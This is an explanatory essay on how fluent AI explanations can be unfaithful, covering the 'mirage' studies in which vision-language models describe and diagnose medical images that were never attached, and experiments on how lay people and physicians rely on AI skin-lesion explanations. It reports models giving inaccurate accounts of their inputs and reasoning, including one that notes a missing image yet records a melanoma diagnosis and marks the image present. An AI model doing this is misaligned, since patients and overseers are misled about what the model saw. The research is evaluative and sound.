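# Fluent AI explanations that hide missing evidence or a mismatched model of the world

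## What an explanation can leave out, and how a reviewer can check

An AI explanation is a system's account, in words or pictures, of why it arrived at an answer. Most people now encounter these explanations as prose from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This prose is usually clear and often sounds expert, but it may cite evidence the system never received, use a technical term to mean something other than what the reader assumes, or leave out the process that produced the answer.

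A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text so far. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) notes that this procedure is the same for intermediate reasoning and for the final answer. When asked for an explanation, the model runs the procedure again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model explaining its own prediction has no access to the process that produced the prediction. Developers also optimise models to write coherent and helpful text, which makes the explanation easy to believe. A model can write equally fluent sentences about an X-ray it received and one it did not, so fluency does not show that an explanation is based on evidence.

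### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. They take the terms from earlier work, and most later work relies on their distinction. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is accurate, and faithful if it correctly reports what produced the system's answer. Their example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then supplies reasons for another model's decisions. Its output resembles what people write, but nothing ties it to the decision. They imagine a judge who reads such a text beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be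 the worst case in that setting.

Readers cannot tell by close reading whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that readers who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, since sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, but the highlights would show nothing about how the system decided. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation does not guarantee a correct answer, because a model can accurately report how it reached a wrong one.

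Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that the verdicts can vary with the task and the model. Some results are encouraging. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of themselves helped other models predict their behaviour, and for the best performers they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer should change, then checked whether it did. Each doubling of model size was associated with a gain of 12 percentage points. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear trend with size among proprietary models, so it isn't safe to assume that larger models will close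 the gap between explanation and decision process. Still, explanations can be informative even without direct access to that process, and Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree looks right.

A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after it has chosen an answer. A chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before the answer, and this text improves accuracy on hard problems. Experiments with hints planted in the question have shown that a chain of thought can still leave out what determined the answer. Levy and colleagues argue that the text is stored working state for the model rather than an explanation.

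A language model passes its input through a series of stages called layers. Its internal state at one layer and one position in the text is a list of numbers called an activation. If a model has anything like the concept "irregular border", that concept exists as some pattern in these numbers. A system's world model is the structure of the subject matter that its internal states and behaviour imply. For example, a route planner's directions imply a certain layout of streets. Representation mismatch is a difference between the concepts or world model a system uses to compute and those people use to write and read its explanation. Alignment theorists study one version of it as a formal problem called ontology mismatch.

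### One invented sentence and three faults

In an invented example, a patient photographs a mole, a clinic runs the case through an AI system, and the system writes, "The lesion has an irregular border, so melanoma is likely."

The sentence has the form of ordinary medical reasoning. *SketchXplain* (2026), a study of visual explanations for image classifiers, lists the "ABCD" signs of melanoma as asymmetry, border irregularity (ragged edges), colour variation and a diameter above 6 mm. Real systems are prompted to write this way. *Skin-R1* (2025), which trains a dermatology model on images and text, includes a prompt for the clinical features and visual observations that support the diagnosis. Engineers can also build a program for which such a sentence would be faithful. *A Machine Vision Approach to Preliminary Skin Lesion Assessments* (McGill, Khreis and Radaideh, 2026) describes a program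 that scores the border as one of four features and combines the scores into a total that determines whether a lesion is classified as benign or malignant, so the border does contribute to the verdict. In the invented clinic it might not, for any of the following reasons.

**No image arrived.** The upload failed, and the model received only the patient's typed question. It still mentioned an "irregular border," a stock phrase in writing about melanoma. This is confabulation, a specific and plausible statement that the evidence does not support, made without intent to deceive. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work in which language models answered questions even though their inputs lacked the necessary information.

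**"Irregular" measures a different property.** The system received the image and used a feature labelled "irregular", but the feature doesn't measure what a dermatologist means by the word. *SketchXplain* had skin images without ABCD labels, so it used simple image-processing rules to estimate the four signs and used the estimates as training labels. Suppose the clinic's system learned from a rule that divides the square of the outline's perimeter by its area, scaled so that a circle scores 1. A smooth oval three times as long as it is wide scores about 1.5. The system would call it irregular, but a dermatologist looking for ragged edges would not.

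If doctors more often measure the lesions that worry them, a classifier trained on their photographs can learn to treat a ruler beside a mole as a sign of cancer. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a commercially approved classifier on 130 lesions, 107 of them harmless moles, with and without digitally added scale bars. Without the bars, it correctly cleared 87.9 percent of the harmless moles. With four of the six types of bar, that share fell to between 0 and 43.9 percent, so at worst it flagged every harmless mole. The added bars seem a fair substitute for real ones, since *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), a paper on correcting such biases, reports that the same team found no statistically significant difference between the two.

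That classifier is several years old and wrote no explanations, but Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the problem persists. In *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, they write that even models designed to justify a diagnosis by showing similar example images often learn image artefacts as examples and then display them as evidence. They are introducing a rival method, so they have a reason to stress this weakness.

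The patient may have melanoma in every one of these cases. With the missing image, the sentence would be true by luck. With the mismatched feature, it might be a faithful report that the reader misunderstands. In the ruler case, the lesion could be malignant and its border as ragged as the system states, but the word "so" would be false because the border was not the reason for the diagnosis. The clinic can't use a biopsy that confirms the diagnosis to determine which of these cases it is dealing with, and the system may misdiagnose the next patient.

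### Three ways to check

The most direct check is to look at the evidence the explanation should rest on, such as an image, a source text, data, code or a log. In the clinic, a reviewer would open the system's log to see whether an image file reached the model, then look at the photograph. This would quickly reveal a missing image or a ruler in the photograph, although the ruler's presence would not prove that it affected the score. A reviewer who does not know what dermatologists mean by "irregular" would probably miss that the system uses the word differently.

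An alternative representation puts the same content in another form, such as a map, a formal proof or a diagram of internal computation, which makes different errors visible. To check the ruler's influence, the clinic could rerun the case on a copy of the photograph with the ruler cropped out. If the score collapses, the border was not driving it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the general version, called erasure, which removes whatever the explanation identifies as important and tests whether the decision changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests carry over cleanly to language models, which may answer from stored knowledge regardless of the input, or react to an altered input because it looks unnatural. To reveal the mismatched feature, the clinic could sort a sheet of lesion outlines by "irregularity" score, which would place smooth ovals near ragged shapes.

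Specialist review is a check by an expert in the subject. A dermatologist who sees the smooth oval will reject the word "irregular", but a lay reader may find the technical vocabulary convincing, a risk that Herrewijnen and colleagues note for medical explanations generally. If the dermatologist has only the written report, however, she cannot know that the system never received an image. If she is given a photograph of a ragged border, she will agree with the sentence even though the ruler still determines the system's score. Her expertise helps her judge whether the statement is true of the lesion, but only indirectly whether it was the system's reason.

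### Overreliance and discrimination

An explanation also changes what its reader does, and researchers can measure this without seeing inside the system. Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the example of a doctor who accepts a diagnosis without asking whether it fits the symptoms. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct answer. Discrimination is a reviewer's ability to accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones, as distinct from accepting more of both. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as having this ability and acting on it.

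An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose the question has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong AI answer always leaves the right one.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers accepted | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 40% | 50% |
| Gap between the two rates | 30 points | 30 points |
| Right decisions if the AI is right 75% of the time | 67.5% | 72.5% |
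| Right decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | 65% | 65% |
| Right decisions if the AI is right 25% of the time | 62.5% | 57.5% |

The explanation has persuaded readers without informing them, since they accept ten more answers in every hundred whether the answers are right or wrong. Whether this helps them depends entirely on how good the AI already was. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes this with signal-detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. Following correct advice is a hit, following wrong advice is a false alarm, and the ability to tell correct advice from wrong is distinct from a general readiness to accept advice. (The theory's index of that ability, d′, would be 0.78 for the first column and 0.84 for the second, a very slight improvement.) The paper also found that accepting advice freely can help even people who discriminate poorly, provided the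 AI is more accurate than they are. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped anyone see errors.

An experiment with real participants gave results close to those in the table. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1 that was right on exactly 75 percent of the listings. The plainest display gave only an overall verdict. The richest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with a written explanation for each verdict. With the richest display, participants accepted correct advice more often than with the plainest (77.4 percent, up from 67.8), but they also accepted wrong advice more often (64.6 percent, up from 56.2). They made the right decision 66.9 percent of the time, up from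 61.8 but still below the 75 percent they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

The result for written explanations alone is less clear. They raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60.0 to 62.3 percent, which could easily be chance. Only a quarter of the trials involved wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

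The separate verdicts did more harm. When participants could see that the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed, they overrode wrong advice in 25 percent of cases, compared with 37.5 percent when the display hid the agreement. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct, and both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. A reviewer who asks one model for a second opinion may therefore learn little new. The study excluded professional dealers, but among the ordinary buyers who took part, those who knew more about cars were somewhat more likely to override wrong advice.

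## Medical findings described from images that were never supplied

Anyone can reproduce the failed upload in the invented clinic by asking a model about an image without attaching it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic this way. When they asked GPT-5 about abnormal findings on a chest X-ray, it returned a report in the format radiologists use, describing clear lungs and a normal-sized heart. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro about signs of a stroke on an MRI scan, it described a bright area in the left half of the brain, named the artery that supplies that area and diagnosed an acute infarction.

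Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage and distinguish it from an ordinary hallucination. In a hallucination, the model starts from a real task or input and fills in false details, such as an invented citation in an essay or an extra object in a photograph. In a mirage, the model treats a nonexistent input as if the user had supplied it and bases the rest of its answer on that. A reader can catch a hallucinated object by checking the photograph, but a mirage may contain no such error, since the diagnosis can be correct and the reasoning coherent.

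To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a test of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from radiology to licence plates and satellite views. Each question refers to an image, but the researchers attach none and do not mention its absence. GPT-5 checks whether each reply mentions the missing image or expresses uncertainty. The mirage rate, which is the share of replies that do neither, averaged more than 60 percent. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate reached 90 to 100 percent for most models.

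These rates come from the programming interfaces that developers use. In the ordinary chat interfaces, the models flagged the missing image more often, until the researchers added a line stating that there was one attachment. The 60 percent figure therefore applies more to automated pipelines than to a patient typing into a chatbot. The scoring is also a little crude, because a refusal for an unrelated reason would count as a mirage.

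Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to training. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, learns to predict an answer A from a question Q and an image V, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model that uses them, by exactly I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V), where H is uncertainty about the answer. This difference is how much the image reduces that uncertainty once the question is known. If the question nearly settles the answer, the difference is close to zero and training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image. Training data also contain no questions with missing images, so the model never learns how to respond to them.

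Ahmed and colleagues then trained ten base models to decline to answer when the image was blank or belonged to another question. Mirage rates on such inputs fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. However, the training also led to refusals of valid images. One model refused between 3.5 and 25 percent of them across four training runs.

### Diagnoses without an image

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram, a pathology slide and a skin mole, 200 times each, again with no image. The prompt falsely stated "number of image attachments: 1", imitating the text that software adds when an image is present. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.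 Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the answers lean towards alarming findings because images are chosen for training collections when they show something noteworthy.

Later models do better on the same request, though not reliably. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) sent it to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 100 times per condition, for X-rays, MRI scans and moles. When the prompt gave no details about the patient, Claude always refused, and Gemini named a diagnosis in at most about 6 percent of replies. GPT-5.4 named one in 11 percent of replies about X-rays and 19 percent about moles. The models had to reply on a structured form with a field for whether an image was present, which may have encouraged caution. Vohra warns against comparing these rates with earlier ones.

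Claude and GPT-5.4 both gave diagnoses without being given an image. Adding the words "I am a 65-year-old white man" made Claude diagnose melanoma in 94 of 100 replies about a mole. Replacing "skin mole" with "skin lesion" brought back refusals in all 100. GPT-5.4 gave diagnoses for all twelve patient descriptions in all three fields. In replies about a young Black patient's X-ray, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 77 percent of the time. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so Vohra can't say whether the models reproduced a bias or a fair estimate of prevalence.

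In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the image was missing but still named melanoma in the diagnosis field. A reviewer who read only the prose would log a refusal, while hospital software that read only the field would record a suspected melanoma. Claude also marked the image as present in all 100 replies, so a clinic can't rely on asking the model whether it received an image.

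### What accuracy without images measures

Developers usually support claims about visual ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues ran six of them with the images left out. They define the mirage score as a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. MMMU-Pro, for example, has 1,730 four-option questions from 30 academic subjects. GPT-5.1 answered 47.9 percent of them (829) correctly without images and 76.0 percent with them, a mirage score of 63 percent. Average mirage scores over four models and the six benchmarks were 70 to 80 percent.

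Part of any mirage score can come from lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random on four-option questions would get 25 percent right, so if it scored 76 percent with images, its mirage score would be 33 percent. On VQA-RAD, a medical benchmark of yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 75 percent with images (an invented figure) would get a mirage score of 67 percent by guessing at random without them. Subtracting the chance score from both accuracies before dividing gives a fairer ratio. The table does this for two models, using the counts and accuracies in *Mirage*.

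| Model and benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Chance | Ratio after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 25% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 20% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 20% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 25% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 20% | 31% |
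| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 20% | 25% |

The ratios shrink but stay well above zero, so the text of many questions helps a model find the answer. Asadi and colleagues also write that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy that images brought. Their figures for Gemini 3 Pro on the two medical sets contradict this: accuracy without images was 37.9 points against a gain of 39.9 on one, and 32.1 against 36.7 on the other. Those figures may come from a different run, but as it stands the claim is too strong.

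The most quoted result concerns ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions it beat every leading multimodal model they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The radiologоists' score probably comes from *ReXVQA* (2025), which reports a comparison with three radiology residents on 200 cases, the best of whom scored 77.27 percent. Because the small model never saw the X-rays, it must have learned patterns in the wording and answers of the training questions.

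The model also wrote explanations, and Asadi and colleagues judged some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations. These are a very clear case of plausible but unfaithful explanation, because any sentence that cites something visible on the X-ray misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks in the table when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. It scored higher in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects when the prompt didn't mention the missing image, and higher in 5 when it was told to guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model behaving as if an image exists picks up cues that it does not use when told to guess without one. If so, benchmark designers who look for faulty questions by asking models to guess will miss some. The inference is shaky, because the guessing prompt changed the task as well as the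 model's information, and the researchers did not look inside the model. Some refusals seem justified. In *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, GPT-5 declined to answer 260 questions whose images were missing. When told to guess anyway, it was right on 25.0 percent of the questions it answered, where chance was about 20 percent.

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Evaluators run every model under comparison on the benchmark without images, delete each question that at least one model got right, and then test all the models on the remaining questions with images. With three models, this left 25 percent of MMMU-Pro, 26 percent of MedXpertQA-MM and 23 percent of MicroVQA. The filter also deletes questions that a model guessed correctly by chance. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 58 percent of four-option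 questions and 49 percent of five-option ones, so B-Clean would discard about half of a benchmark even if none of its questions could be answered without the images.

The filter also biases the remaining questions against the models, because it keeps the ones they guessed wrong from the text alone. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing. The model rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the models that swapped places were only one or two points apart on about 500 questions or fewer, a difference well within chance. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures.

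### Whether models use the images they receive

The chest X-ray result shows that something is wrong with the benchmark. The AI critic Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took it as a sign that something is "deeply wrong", but a result from a model that can't accept images is not evidence about whether other models use the images they are given. A radiologist who hears that a patient has a fever and a productive cough might pick pneumonia from four options without seeing the X-ray, and nobody would conclude that she ignores X-rays. Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images, and their own filter is evidence that models do. On the MMMU-Pro questions that none of the three models had answered correctly without images, the same models scored 67 to 73 percent with them.

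Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested whether models use the image. They kept a yes-or-no question fixed and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. The new X-ray either agreed with the original about the finding in question or showed the opposite. A model that uses the image should change its answer more often when the new X-ray shows the opposite.

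Three of the five multimodal systems in the test changed their correct answers more often when a new X-ray showed the opposite of the original than when it agreed with it. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48 percent of its correct answers when the new X-ray showed the opposite and 26 percent when it agreed. Yet with no image at all, it still reproduced 64 percent of its correct answers, which on the strong reading of *Mirage* would suggest that it mostly ignored the images. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether the new X-ray agreed with the original or showed the opposite.

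Even the systems that used the image kept roughly half of their correct answers when the X-ray contradicted those answers. Lotfinia and colleagues also show that an unbalanced test can be badly misleading. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, a text-only model scored 91.8 percent, and answering yes every time would have scored 100. On 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent, while the AI systems scored 50 to 73 percent. This clear human advantage was absent on ReXVQA, although the models and questions were different.

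How much the image matters also varies by benchmark. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found that removing images sharply lowered scores on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* but had little effect on questions from *JAMA*. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), AI models judged whether other models' answers to questions about images were correct. Replacing the image with a blank one made the judges worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition, so those judges were using the image to some extent.

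### When half of the message is missing

Missing text can be harder to notice than a missing image, because what remains may still read as a complete question. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical dialogues. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then replied to all 50. A good reply would acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. In one case GPT-5.5 instead wrote a full three-month plan for a woman with postpartum depression.

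The same four models then judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, rated a sample of 50 without knowing which model had written each reply. On that sample, the AI judges rated between 66 and 84 percent of the replies appropriate, while the clinicians rated 52 and 70 percent appropriate and Afrasyab 54 percent. All four AI judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. Agreement among the AI judges was weak evidence that a reply was appropriate, since the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four had approved. GPT-5.5 also judged that it had overcommitted in 14 percent of its own replies, while the other three judges put the figure at 30 percent on average.

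The sample is small, with 50 rated replies to only 33 different prompts, and some of the prompts were cut clumsily. Of the 33, 24 broke off in the middle of a word and 14 could still be answered as they stood. The gap between the AI judges and the clinicians was wider on the clinical questions that Afrasyab judged had really lost necessary information. The AI judges approved 79 percent of those replies on average, while the clinicians approved 46 and 68 percent. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 74 percent of replies. Afrasyab suggests that they may hold different but defensible policies, one preferring to ask before advising and the other accepting conditional advice, in which case no panel could supply a single correct rate. I would still trust the clinicians over the AI judges here, but I would treat their approval rates as a range.

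### Checking the input

The quickest way to expose a mirage is to check the log for the image file, as in the invented clinic. Challenging the model's answer does not work. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) replaced the image with a blank placeholder in 60 Italian medical exam questions. The model remarked on the blank image in 35 cases but declined to answer in only 4 to 6. When the researchers claimed that a consensus favoured another answer, the model abandoned 98 percent of the answers it had given without the image and 94 percent of those it had given with it. That difference is too small to show which answers were based on evidence.

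A file recorded in the log may still be the wrong one or show nothing useful. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers covered the lesion in 200 skin images, and the medical model MedGemma-4B still gave a diagnosis in 88 percent of cases. When asked to describe the image first, it declined to diagnose in 72 percent. Ahmed and colleagues found that the mirages remaining after their training were concentrated on images of the right kind from the wrong case, such as another patient's chest X-ray. So someone has to open the image and check whose it is and what it shows.

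The other test is to run the question with and without the image and compare the answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) relies on this comparison because the output doesn't show when a model that has an image answers from the text instead. A heart-diagnosis system from a companion study makes such comparisons before it answers. Asadi and colleagues report that this reduced its mirage rate to zero without losing accuracy, though the system is their own. For a single patient, an unchanged answer is ambiguous because the age and symptoms may point to the same diagnosis as the scan. Over many patients, swapping in images that show the opposite finding is more informative, but it requires images whose correct reading is already known.

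A changed answer shows that the system used the image, but its explanation may still name the wrong part of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out only the region that radiologists had marked as showing the finding. This changed 17 to 34 percent of the correct answers from the three multimodal systems that used the image, while covering an equal area elsewhere changed 3 to 15 percent. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, two of the three systems never changed a correct answer when the marked region was covered. Either system could therefore have described the collapse correctly without relying on it, as in the example of the ruler beside the mole.

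## Doctors and lay people diagnosing skin disease with AI explanations

When an image does reach the AI system, the person reading the explanation can usually look at the same image. How much that helps depends on what the reader knows to look for. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in two online experiments, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians. Their preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, appeared in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

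### Two tasks and four forms of help

Lay participants judged from photographs whether each lesion was a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They first completed a short tutorial on the ABCDE signs (the four ABCD signs plus E for evolving, meaning change over time). Each then judged 12 images from a pool of 82, which Xu and colleagues had balanced between melanomas and moles and between light and dark skin.

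The physicians also saw 12 photographs, but their task was harder. For each photograph, they typed their top three diagnoses, with an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases to help with spelling. Ten of the photographs each showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a common type of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears by itself), Lyme disease, and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer of immune cells in the skin). The other two showed conditions from a further set of 30.

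An image classifier gave advice in each experiment, and Xu and colleagues chose the images to control how often it was right. Each lay participant received ten correct verdicts and two wrong ones, which is close to the classifier's real performance. Physicians received correct verdicts on about 79 percent of cases, far above the 47.8 percent accuracy that the physicians' model averaged in testing across the four main conditions.

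Each participant received one of four forms of help. The simplest was the classifier's verdict with a confidence level. The second added a heat map colouring the areas of the photograph that contributed most to the verdict. The third added three similar photographs from the classifier's training data, and the fourth added a few bullet points written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images.

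The classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V explained it. GPT-4V received the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, and was instructed to explain that diagnosis from the image and to list only criteria it was certain of. It had no access to the classifier's internal computation, so its text was a post-hoc explanation of another system's decision, much like the text generator's output in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Whenever the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V had to justify a wrong diagnosis. The heat map and the similar photographs, by contrast, came from the classifier's internal states.

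### How lay people responded

AI help raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 percent, still below the 83.3 percent they would have reached by accepting every AI verdict. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that the AI helped people find more cancers.

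The table gives the change in lay accuracy, in percentage points, for each form of help.

| Form of help | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text produced the largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. The gain was 56 percent larger than with the verdict alone, and the loss was 45 percent larger. Lay participants had only two answers to choose from, so anyone who became less accurate when the AI was wrong had switched to its answer. The text seems to have made people more willing to follow the AI without making them much better at judging when to do so. It did better overall than the verdict alone because the AI was right five times out of six.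 If the effects stayed the same, the text would do worse than the verdict alone with an AI that was right in fewer than about 58 percent of cases.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a wrong model hurts lay people's performance more than a right one helps it. The table supports this, but part of the difference arises because people who are right about 70 percent of the time without help can gain at most 30 percentage points and lose as many as 70.

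The evidence that text is more persuasive than the other aids is also fairly modest. Compared with the verdict alone, the text's extra gain when the AI was right and its extra loss when the AI was wrong could each be due to chance. The difference was significant only when Xu and colleagues combined the two by measuring the swing between right and wrong cases. Each participant saw two wrong verdicts, so the estimates for those cases are noisy.

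GPT-4V's explanations rarely described signs that were absent from the photograph. More often, they cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the classifier had labelled a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole that looks unusual, as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation for that diagnosis included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A participant who checked the photograph would have found some asymmetry, which the tutorial had just taught was a sign of melanoma, so checking would have strengthened the wrong belief. Xu and colleagues suggest that naming a feature such as an irregular border can also lead people to interpret an ambiguous image to fit the text.

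Zewe reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint supports this only indirectly. Three dermatologists scored every explanation from one to five for correctness and for how much it would help a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues classed an explanation as low quality if its average score on either measure fell below three. When the AI was right and the explanation was low quality, text raised lay accuracy by roughly 9 points more than similar photographs and 11 to 12 points more than heat maps. Text had no such advantage when the explanations were good.

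That comparison is between poor text and poor pictures, but testing the claim about vagueness requires comparing poor text with good text. The preprint's statistical model implies that poor text brought a gain about 10 points larger than good text when the AI was right, and made almost no difference when the AI was wrong. However, the model terms behind that estimate were not statistically significant, and the poor explanations may have accompanied different kinds of image. It is safer to conclude that lay people trusted the text almost as much when dermatologists thought it was poor. When the AI was wrong, confidence also matched accuracy less well among people who had read the text than among people who had the other aids.

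### What physicians could check

Without AI help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5 percent of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was correct in only 16.1 percent. AI help raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The next table shows the change for first diagnoses. The preprint plots the gains with correct advice but does not give the numbers, so the middle column is a calculation that assumes the AI was right on eight of the ten main cases and accuracy did not change on the other two.

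| Form of help | AI right (calculated) | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | about +32 | 0 to 2 points | +25.8 |
| Heat map | about +27 | 0 to 2 points | +21.6 |
| Similar photographs | about +26 | 0 to 2 points | +21.0 |
| Language-model text | about +22 | 0 to 2 points | +17.7 |

The AI's verdict alone helped physicians most and the text explanation helped them least, almost the reverse of the order for lay people, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. Wrong verdicts barely changed physicians' accuracy with any form of help, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors.

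Prior knowledge could protect physicians by letting them interpret the photograph independently. Orson Xu, the lead author, told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion. Someone who knows that benign moles can be asymmetrical will see that the remark about the two halves of the dysplastic nevus is true but does not settle the diagnosis. A lay reader can confirm the remark but can't tell how much it should count toward the diagnosis.

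This account is plausible, but the physicians' scores are weak evidence for it. Physicians who are right 11.5 percent of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have accepted an AI error without any change in score, so accuracy could not measure overreliance on most of the cases where the AI was wrong. The lay task had neither problem, so comparing the lay participants' loss of 21 points with the physicians' loss of almost nothing exaggerates the difference between the groups.

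Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difference in difficulty by giving 320 medical students the physicians' task. They counted participants as deferential if they never got a case right when the AI got it wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's biomedical informatics department at Columbia, presents the comparison as evidence that resistance grows with clinical experience.

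This comparison is fairer because both groups faced the same cases, but the measure mixes deference with ability. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5 percent chance of being right on each of two cases would get both wrong 78 percent of the time, and would then count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8 against 72.5 percent among lay people). Weaker diagnosticians are more likely to be classed as deferential even if they ignore the AI. This measure therefore can't establish that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead, though that may well be true.

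The text did benefit physicians in one way. Confidence correlated much more strongly with accuracy among those who read it (0.49) than among physicians without AI help (0.08). Xu and colleagues believe that caution about the text made these physicians think harder.

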